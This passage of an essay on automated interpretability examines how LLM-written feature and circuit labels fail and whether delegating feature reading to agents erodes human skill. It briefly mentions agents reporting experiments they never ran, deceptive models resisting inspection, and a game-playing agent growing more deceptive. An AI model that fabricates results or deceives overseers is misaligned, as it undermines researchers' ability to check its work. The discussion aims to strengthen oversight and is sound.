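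The other tasks raise a similar problem. Claude did not recognise the boxes task, but from a single example it guessed a mechanism broadly like the published one. Researchers have explained only a small number of circuits in this much detail, and a well-informed guess can get much of the answer right.

#### Errors in the human explanations

The agent also exposed some doubtful human labels. An earlier paper had described one head in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show it attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The original label came from a study of one type of sentence, so ordinary text may be an unfairly broad test. Still, anyone who took the label literally would misjudge what the head usually does.

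In the circuit for tracking boxes, the published explanation groups 40 heads as "value fetchers", which retrieve the correct object. Both systems labeled several of them differently. The researchers then ran three tests on 500 prompts and found that some of the heads didn't behave as described. One test replaced a head's output to see whether the correct answer became more likely, which would suggest that the head had been suppressing it.

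A benchmark based on published explanations penalises an agent for noticing such problems. The agent would lose credit for correctly disputing the previous-token label and gain credit for repeating it. Developers who improved their agents against this benchmark would be training them to copy human mistakes.

#### Comparing heads by swapping them

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a measure that doesn't use the published explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

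$$d(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The first term measures how much the predictions change when the researchers swap the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to. The second does the same for the weights that determine what each head passes on. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which OpenAI also used in its ablation score.

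A silhouette score then measures how well the heads are grouped. It compares each head's average distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. If these are 0.20 and 0.25, the score is (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.25 = 0.20. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

| Circuit | Published groups | Agent, mean | One-shot system, mean | Random groups |
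|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 Small | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Coloured objects, GPT-2 Medium | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Tracking boxes, LLaMA-7B | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The researchers don't report a score for the circuit that compares years. Both systems did better than random grouping on the other five, but the agent beat the one-shot system on only two. The published groups did at least as well as the average run of either system on all five, so the human work was good overall despite some doubtful labels. Results varied considerably between runs. On acronyms, the best run of each system scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published groups.

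This measure can show that two heads belong together without relying on written descriptions of them, but it can't show that their shared label is correct. If an agent grouped the heads sensibly but described every group wrongly, the silhouette scores would be unaffected.

### Checks that a random network can pass

Label scores should expose errors before anyone relies on the labels, but a label can score well even when its feature reflects nothing the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing about language, yet in many settings their features received fuzzing scores similar to those of the trained models' features. The gap was wider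 in the smallest models.

The labels for a random network may well be accurate. The network still receives the same numbers each time a word appears, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on that word, and a language model can label it correctly. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the numbers for each word with fresh noise every time it appeared, and scores fell almost to chance. A high score is therefore not evidence that a network has learned the concept in the label.

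A different measure did separate the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely a feature's activation was spread across different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is token *i*'s share of the feature's total activation in its top examples. A feature that fires on only one token scores 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models, the score rose in later layers, where features tend to be more abstract. It stayed lower in the random models because their features mostly tracked individual tokens.

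Méloux and colleagues compare such results with a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent activity related to the people's emotions because the researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. That mistake is easy to fix. AI has harder cases, in which a result is well above chance but no better than a random network would produce.

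They recommend running the same analysis on networks that shouldn't contain the supposed mechanism. A fully random copy tests whether the result depends on training at all. Researchers can also randomise only one part of the network, or use a copy from partway through training, to see where and when the effect appears. Méloux and colleagues call correcting for these artefacts "a low bar". For example, comparison with a random copy wouldn't reveal that "John" is missing from a label, because the neuron did learn something and the label fails to describe it.

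Other controls can catch errors of that kind. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) examines SAE features that predict when a model will answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Many of these features, which someone might label "uncertainty" or "hallucination", are confounded with the question's format, its topic or the arrangement of the answers. One method, HalluSAE, predicted errors successfully, but 95.5% of its features with nonzero weight failed a check for such artefacts.

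### Choosing the label with the highest score

Many pipelines, including Transluce's, write several labels for each feature and keep the one with the highest score. This selection tends to inflate the winning score. Suppose a pipeline writes 25 equally good labels, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score will be about 0.10 too high on average. Méloux and colleagues argue more generally that when the evidence doesn't single out one explanation, the chance of finding a spurious one that fits rises with the number and complexity of the explanations considered. Agents that rewrite a label dozens of times run this risk too.

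Scoring the winner again on new passages would remove the inflation, but not a bias that the judge applies every time. If a judge scores short labels 0.05 too high, a short label will beat a more accurate one whenever their true scores differ by less than 0.05. This happens for every feature, so the whole catalogue shifts in the same direction. The bias may be large, since a careful human version of the "so far" label scored far below a much shorter one. People who write labels without seeing a score don't have this problem, so selection by score is one way automation can multiply errors.

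### Labels as raw material

Researchers also use existing labels to train new labelling systems. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models to describe a feature given only its direction in the network, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers. A judge then compared the models' labels for new features with Neuronpedia's. The researchers read 100 of the labels that scored zero and found that only 27% were ordinary mistakes by the new model. In 43.5% of cases, the Neuronpedia label was vague or wrong. Most of the rest involved features that fire very rarely.

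These were the worst cases, so 43.5% is not the error rate for Neuronpedia as a whole. They do show that models trained on Neuronpedia's labels don't simply reproduce them. One feature fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia labeled it as technical terms related to computing, while the trained model correctly labeled it as comparisons and contrasts. On simulation, where 100 is perfect prediction, the main trained model's labels averaged 45.1 and the labels it learned from averaged 43.3.

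That improvement is small, and the simulator had learned from Neuronpedia's labels, so it may share some of their tendencies. But the improvement is plausible, because a model trained on thousands of examples can't easily learn mistakes that follow no pattern, so many of them cancel out. Training on old labels may therefore remove random errors but preserve systematic ones that the model can learn, such as always describing what activates a feature and never what the feature promotes.

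Whether anyone would notice a copied error depends on the test. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also trains a model on filtered Neuronpedia labels, and one of its scores measures agreement between the new labels and existing ones. On that score, a mistake copied from the training data would count as a success. The trained system also works on SAEs it has never seen and, after a small adjustment, on other language models, so an error could spread from one catalogue to features that the original pipeline never examined. *SAEExplainer* (2026) starts from Neuronpedia's default labels too, but it checks whether text written from a new label activates the feature, and a copied mistake can fail that test.

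Labels also determine what people and agents find. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using evidence besides automated descriptions. Someone who searched only the descriptions for "John" would not find the "John" neuron. This omission is more damaging than an error on a page someone has opened, because the searcher has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Some direct evidence suggests that labels can make later work worse. Tian and colleagues gave a language model example passages and prompted it to generate similar ones. When they added automated labels to the prompts, the new passages were less likely to activate the features. After reading samples, the researchers concluded that some labels were too general and imprecise.

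#### When an argument needs five labels

Errors become more serious when a conclusion depends on several labels. Suppose an investigator traces a model's answer through five features, and the explanation works only if all five labels are right. If a proportion *e* of labels is wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

$$P=(1-e)^5$$

If an argument relies on five labels whose errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 82% when 4% of labels are wrong and 15% when 32% are. Both rates come from the audit of 50 Delphi labels, where 4% were factually wrong and 32% had a fault more serious than being unclear or long-winded. An argument that needs only roughly accurate labels might be safe, but one that depends on exact boundaries or output effects probably isn't.

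Label errors are independent if an error in one label gives no information about the others. That is unlikely when the same model wrote all five labels from the same corpus. Suppose labels are wrong 4% of the time for half the subjects an investigator might study and 60% of the time for the other half. The average error rate is still 32%, but the five features in one investigation usually concern the same subject. When they do, the chance that all five labels are right is about 41%, compared with 15% from the simple formula.

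Shared causes therefore make some investigations safer than the formula suggests and others much worse. The chance that all five labels are wrong rises from 0.3% to 3.9%. This matters most when an investigator treats five labels as separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, since the labels may agree because they share a fault.

Errors in human labels would compound in the same way if they were equally common. But a person who opens five feature pages can read the passages and notice when one doesn't fit its label, while an agent that receives only the labels can't.

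### Ways to catch the errors

The best defence against label errors is a test that a wrong label is likely to fail. Near misses can expose a label that is too broad, and steering can expose one that misses an output effect. Writing new text from a description is a weaker test. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode. Text written from the label "Colorado" could activate it every time without revealing the other mode. An agent also needs inputs that don't come from its own hypothesis, including passages from other corpora, which Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended.

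Using a different model as the judge helps when the first model favours its own style, but less so when both models learned the same thing in training. Haklay and colleagues had Claude write the explanations and GPT-5 judge them, yet both could recall much of the indirect object circuit. Models from different companies may still have been trained on the same papers, and may both favour short labels. Their agreement is stronger evidence when the features are new and the judge must predict activations instead of recognising a familiar explanation.

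People can also check a random sample. If 2% of labels share a fault, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Checking that sample would take 25 hours at ten minutes per label. The sample size needed is practically the same for a catalogue of 16,000 features as for one of a million. The reviewers still have to recognise the fault, and rarer faults require a larger sample.

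The check is much less useful if reviewers see the machine's answer first. For *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), two experts sorted SAE features into categories while seeing GPT-4o's suggestions. They agreed on 84.2% of the features, but they may have agreed partly because they followed the same suggestions. It would be better for reviewers to write their own labels before seeing the machine's. Tian and colleagues' blind ratings are a good model, since they included real examples and unrelated passages to check that the raters were paying attention.

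Errors with a shared cause are easier to repair once someone finds them. Adding output effects to a pipeline's evidence could correct thousands of labels like the one that omitted "John", whereas people's individual mistakes usually need correcting one at a time. Rerunning a one-pass pipeline is easy, but tracking down the systems trained on the old labels, and the conclusions people had drawn from them, would be much harder.

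## Whether browsing builds intuition that automation would erode

Checks on automated labels work only if reviewers can recognise a bad label. Defenders of browsing say that people acquire this ability by reading features, and would lose it if agents did all the reading. Their argument combines three claims, any of which could be false on its own: browsing builds a skill, the skill improves research, and delegating the work erodes the skill. Researchers might learn a lot from browsing that never helps them answer a question, or they might keep what they learned for years after they stop.

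### Whether reading features teaches people anything

The evidence that browsing builds a skill is mostly testimony. Cammarata and others report that months of browsing changed how they think about networks, but we can't tell from their accounts how much was due to browsing rather than to talent or the experiments they ran. A proper test would measure how well people predict the behaviour of unfamiliar features, then measure it again after many hours of browsing.

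In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argues that operators of industrial plants develop working knowledge of a process only through use and feedback. People who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, will probably not understand or remember much of it. This gives some reason to expect that typing test sentences into a feature page teaches more than scrolling through its top examples, because the activations immediately show whether a guess was right.

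Without feedback, people can easily believe they understand something when they don't. Annotators in a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues saw patterns even in some random sets of sentences. So it matters whether explanations that people find helpful actually help them.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They had trained a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and wanted to know how its behaviour changed during training. They ran game transcripts through a Gemma model with an SAE of about 262,000 features and looked for features whose activity rose or fell over training. A language model labelled these features and grouped related ones into hypotheses, for example that the agent increasingly spoke like an emperor. In a separate pipeline, language models summarised the games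 and proposed hypotheses from the summaries.

In the first user study, three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They were asked, among other things, whether each hypothesis was helpful, meaning they would want to explore it further and could do so. They said yes for 90% of the hypotheses from summaries, 85% of those from grouped features and 63% of those from single features.

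In the second study, 32 volunteers read pairs of short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and said which came later. Each volunteer judged five pairs without help and then the same five with a hypothesis to guide them. Without help, they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

| Hypothesis about how the agent changed | Source | Accuracy with the hypothesis |
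|---|---|---|
| Divides the map into "your area" and "my area" more often | SAE features | 100% |
| Focuses more on attacking Germany | Summaries | 89% |
| Adopts an imperial persona more often | SAE features | 83% |
| Offers explicit exchanges more often | SAE features | 46% |
| Deceives other players more often | Summaries | 25% |
| Uses foreign languages more often | SAE features | 20% |
| Has less trouble with its tools | Summaries | 0% |

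Of the 12 hypotheses from SAE features, 7 raised the volunteers' accuracy, and average accuracy across all 12 was 57%. Only one of the 6 hypotheses from summaries raised accuracy. The developers had found the summary hypotheses most helpful, but volunteers averaged 32% with them, which is worse than guessing.

The figures for individual hypotheses are unreliable. The 277 responses cover 18 hypotheses, each tested with and without help, or about eight answers per condition. Someone guessing on eight questions would get two or fewer right about 14% of the time, so the 25% for deception could easily be chance. The published gains also all use the same 48% baseline, although some pairs of passages were probably harder than others.

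The test was also unfair to the summaries. Their hypotheses often describe strategy over a whole game, which a reader can't see in a passage of 250 tokens. Some of the pairs for the foreign-language hypothesis contained no foreign language. The developers rated the hypotheses and volunteers used them, so the two studies don't show that anyone misjudged their own understanding.

Language models and people reacted differently to the hypotheses. A hypothesis about switching to foreign languages raised the accuracy of three model judges by 34 points, while a similar one in the human study lowered people's accuracy by 28 points. A laboratory therefore has to test explanations on its own staff to learn whether they help.

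Yan and colleagues limited each volunteer to ten questions to prevent them from memorising the hypotheses, so the study can't show whether people improve with practice. It tested whether a finished explanation helps a newcomer, which is closer to reading a label than to browsing.

### Whether the skill improves research

The same project gives two examples of what people can discover by examining features. One feature tracked the agent's habit of sending duplicate messages, which was unsurprising because training gave the agent a small reward for every message. While investigating this by hand, the researchers found that the agent had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. They hadn't expected a habit learned for a reward to spread to similar actions.

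In the other example, a training run stopped improving. A simple classifier using 20 SAE features could tell it apart from a successful run by the sixth batch of training, three batches before the rewards diverged. The researchers inspected the features and traced the difference to one that represented correctly ending a phase of the game. The failing agent had never learned to properly use the tool for ending a phase.

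Defenders of browsing have discoveries like these in mind, but there was no comparison group. Someone reading the transcripts might also have noticed the repeated diary entries, and an agent might have noticed both problems. The researchers confirmed the duplicates with a keyword search, so they were easy to find once someone thought to look.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses could improve play. They added ten of them to the instructions of a Qwen model that had not trained on the game, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report that this difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006). But if the spreads they give are standard deviations, ten games on each side would yield a borderline p-value of about 0.06. The player was also a language model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether browsing makes a person a better researcher.

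The remaining evidence is case histories such as these and Cammarata's. A stronger test would have researchers with different amounts of browsing experience audit the same model for a planted behaviour. They would need similar general research experience, because people who have browsed for years have usually done a lot of other interpretability work too.

### Operators who stop operating

There is better evidence that delegation erodes skill, but it comes from other kinds of work. Bainbridge describes experienced plant operators changing a setting in a few smooth steps, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. Skills like this deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated system may have become a novice again. That person has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the job is hardest.

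Automation can also leave people with an arbitrary set of tasks that its designers couldn't automate. If agents describe every feature except the few per cent they can't explain, researchers would work only on the hardest cases, without practice on easier ones. Bainbridge also reports a concern that early automated plants depended on supervisors who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. Many of the people now checking agents' work learned interpretability before the agents existed, so the field may be in a similar position.

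*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on earlier research, not an experiment. Its examples include plants and aircraft, where an operator may have only minutes to act, whereas a researcher who doubts a label can take a week to investigate. But *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, concludes that the ironies remain even though technology has become faster and more reliable.

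### Programmers who learn with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short exercises and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

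The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27. The effect is fairly large, about three quarters of a standard deviation, and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the group without AI learned more by running into errors and fixing them. The median participant in that group hit three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Someone who tests a plausible label and finds that the feature doesn't fire learns in the same way. They miss that lesson when an agent returns only the corrected label.

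How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. The four participants who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with. Retyping the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it didn't noticeably help.

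Participants judged their own learning roughly correctly. The group without AI reported learning more, and some in the AI group wrote that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. This is more encouraging than the Diplomacy results, because researchers who notice that they are learning less can do something about it.

The trial covered one library and about an hour of work. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn. The trial also measured whether people acquire a new skill, which is different from whether they lose one they already have. The results therefore apply most directly to newcomers who use agents from their first day in interpretability. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that do whole tasks to have a larger effect than a chat assistant, but they haven't tested this.

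### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who already had the skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

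Before they had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained significant after adjustment for age and sex.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme soon after the AI arrived, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out almost twice as many of the procedures the researchers counted. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that there were no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. If the busier doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas even if they were just as skilled. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original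 28.4%. The difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the patients or the workload had changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling. A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

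| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases, so the AI seems to have helped the less experienced doctors only while they were using it. But the trial can't rule out a meaningful loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14.

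The two studies may also be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once the AI is gone. Okumura and colleagues found no decline over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period, which could hide a loss.

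Spotting an adenoma resembles browsing in that both involve noticing something unusual in material that mostly looks normal. But these doctors had practised a single visual task for an average of nearly 28 years, and a marker on the screen did part of that task for them. Few people have read features for anywhere near that long, and the features change with every new model. The medical evidence makes erosion plausible in interpretability but doesn't show how large or lasting it would be.

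### How much the loss would matter

Even if delegation erodes the skill, the loss might not matter much. Some of what people learn from browsing is about units that may not deserve the attention. A researcher who became good at reading SAE features would have less use for that knowledge if the field moved to neurons or natural language autoencoders. Some of what people learn is also wrong, as Cammarata and Olah's reading of the car circuit was.

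More general habits, such as thinking of a good control or suspecting the tool when a result looks odd, should remain useful when researchers switch to studying different units. Cammarata had to suspect the tool to make sense of the Titanic neuron. If most of the skill consists of such habits, people could also learn them elsewhere, for instance by debugging code or running behavioural experiments.

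Another reply comes from medicine. In a letter responding to the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what happened there as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the abilities that people need when the tool is missing or misleading. In the same exchange, Budzyń and colleagues call their Polish study hypothesis-generating.

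Being misled by an agent is a more realistic worry for interpretability researchers than losing access to one. Agents have already reported experiments they never ran. Catching this requires reading code and asking what the result should have been, and researchers can practise both without opening a feature page. It is harder to practise noticing when an agent has reported its experiments accurately but misunderstood the feature, unless researchers browse features themselves.

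Reading agents' transcripts might train people as well as browsing does, because a person can follow many more experiments in an hour than they could run by hand. But exposure alone is probably not enough. Retyping AI code did not help Shen and Tamkin's participants learn, and Bainbridge notes that operators who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Readers would probably learn more by predicting each result before looking at it.

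### Models that teach their users

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose making people's understanding a goal in itself. In agentic interpretability, a model helps people understand the model itself over a long conversation, keeps track of what the user knows, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. Despite the name, the term doesn't refer to investigator agents that study another model and report back.

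One hypothetical example is a chess program that has discovered a concept unknown to human players. It works out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then sets puzzles just beyond what the player could solve alone. In another, researchers switch off or amplify parts of a model while it explains how its behaviour is changing. They could then compare its explanation with what they observe.

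This would address the worry about erosion, since the user would keep learning as the tools improved. Shen and Tamkin's trial offers slight support, because the participants who asked for explanations did best. But Kim and colleagues propose the idea without testing it, and they acknowledge that it would be hard to evaluate. Each user's answers change the conversation, so two people would never receive the same lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners where appropriate, which seems risky given how differently models and people responded to the foreign-language hypothesis.

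The method also depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues say it may be the wrong tool for a deliberately deceptive model, and that methods for inspecting the model directly may be better suited to high-stakes safety work. This limitation excludes some of the cases where human intuition would be most valuable. A separate agent could instead teach students using the suspect model's features, but they would still need some way to check what it taught them.

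### Practices that could preserve the skill

Bainbridge recommends giving operators direct control for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that isn't possible. Van de Sande and colleagues likewise want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI off, and to separately track doctors' performance with and without it. Interpretability teams could adapt these ideas.

| Practice | Where the feedback comes from | Main weakness |
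|---|---|---|
| Guess a feature's label before seeing the machine's | Activations on new test sentences | Someone else has chosen the feature |
| Read a random sample of features by hand | Only the tests the reader decides to run | Most features are dull, so attention drifts |
| Run a whole investigation without agents | The results of the experiments | Slow, and people may cheat |
| Search for a fault that a colleague has planted | The colleague reveals the answer | Covers only faults that someone thought of |
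| Predict each result in an agent's log | The next line of the log | The agent has chosen the tests |

Guessing first is probably the most useful exercise for the time it takes, because it adds little to a normal reading of the page and provides feedback every time. The reader should compare the guess with the feature's activations on new sentences, not with the machine's label, because the label may be wrong. At ten minutes per feature, an hour a week would cover about 300 features a year.

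Reading a random sample can also uncover faults in the catalogue. Short sessions are better for this, since Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Neither practice teaches people to choose where to look, which is a large part of browsing. To learn that, they would need time to follow links freely or to complete a whole investigation without an agent.

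Planted faults are the nearest equivalent to a simulator, and researchers have already built models with hidden behaviours that could serve as exercises. The planted faults should stay out of the catalogue that people use for real work, because Bainbridge warns that operators will stop trusting a system if someone deliberately makes it fail more often. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the exercises should teach general strategies for investigating rather than the signs of particular faults.

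Agent-free work may also need some enforcement. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did so in the second pilot, after stricter warnings. The researchers solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking screen recordings, but few laboratories would want to monitor their own staff's screens.

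A team that kept a record of its members' guesses could also test whether browsing builds a skill. A rise in accuracy on unfamiliar features over several months would be better evidence than anyone's impression of having learned something. To isolate the effect of browsing, the team would have to assign some newcomers to read features by hand and others to work only with agents, then test both groups without agents. It would need about 29 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Most interpretability teams are too small for that, but a training programme for new researchers could run the experiment over a few cohorts.
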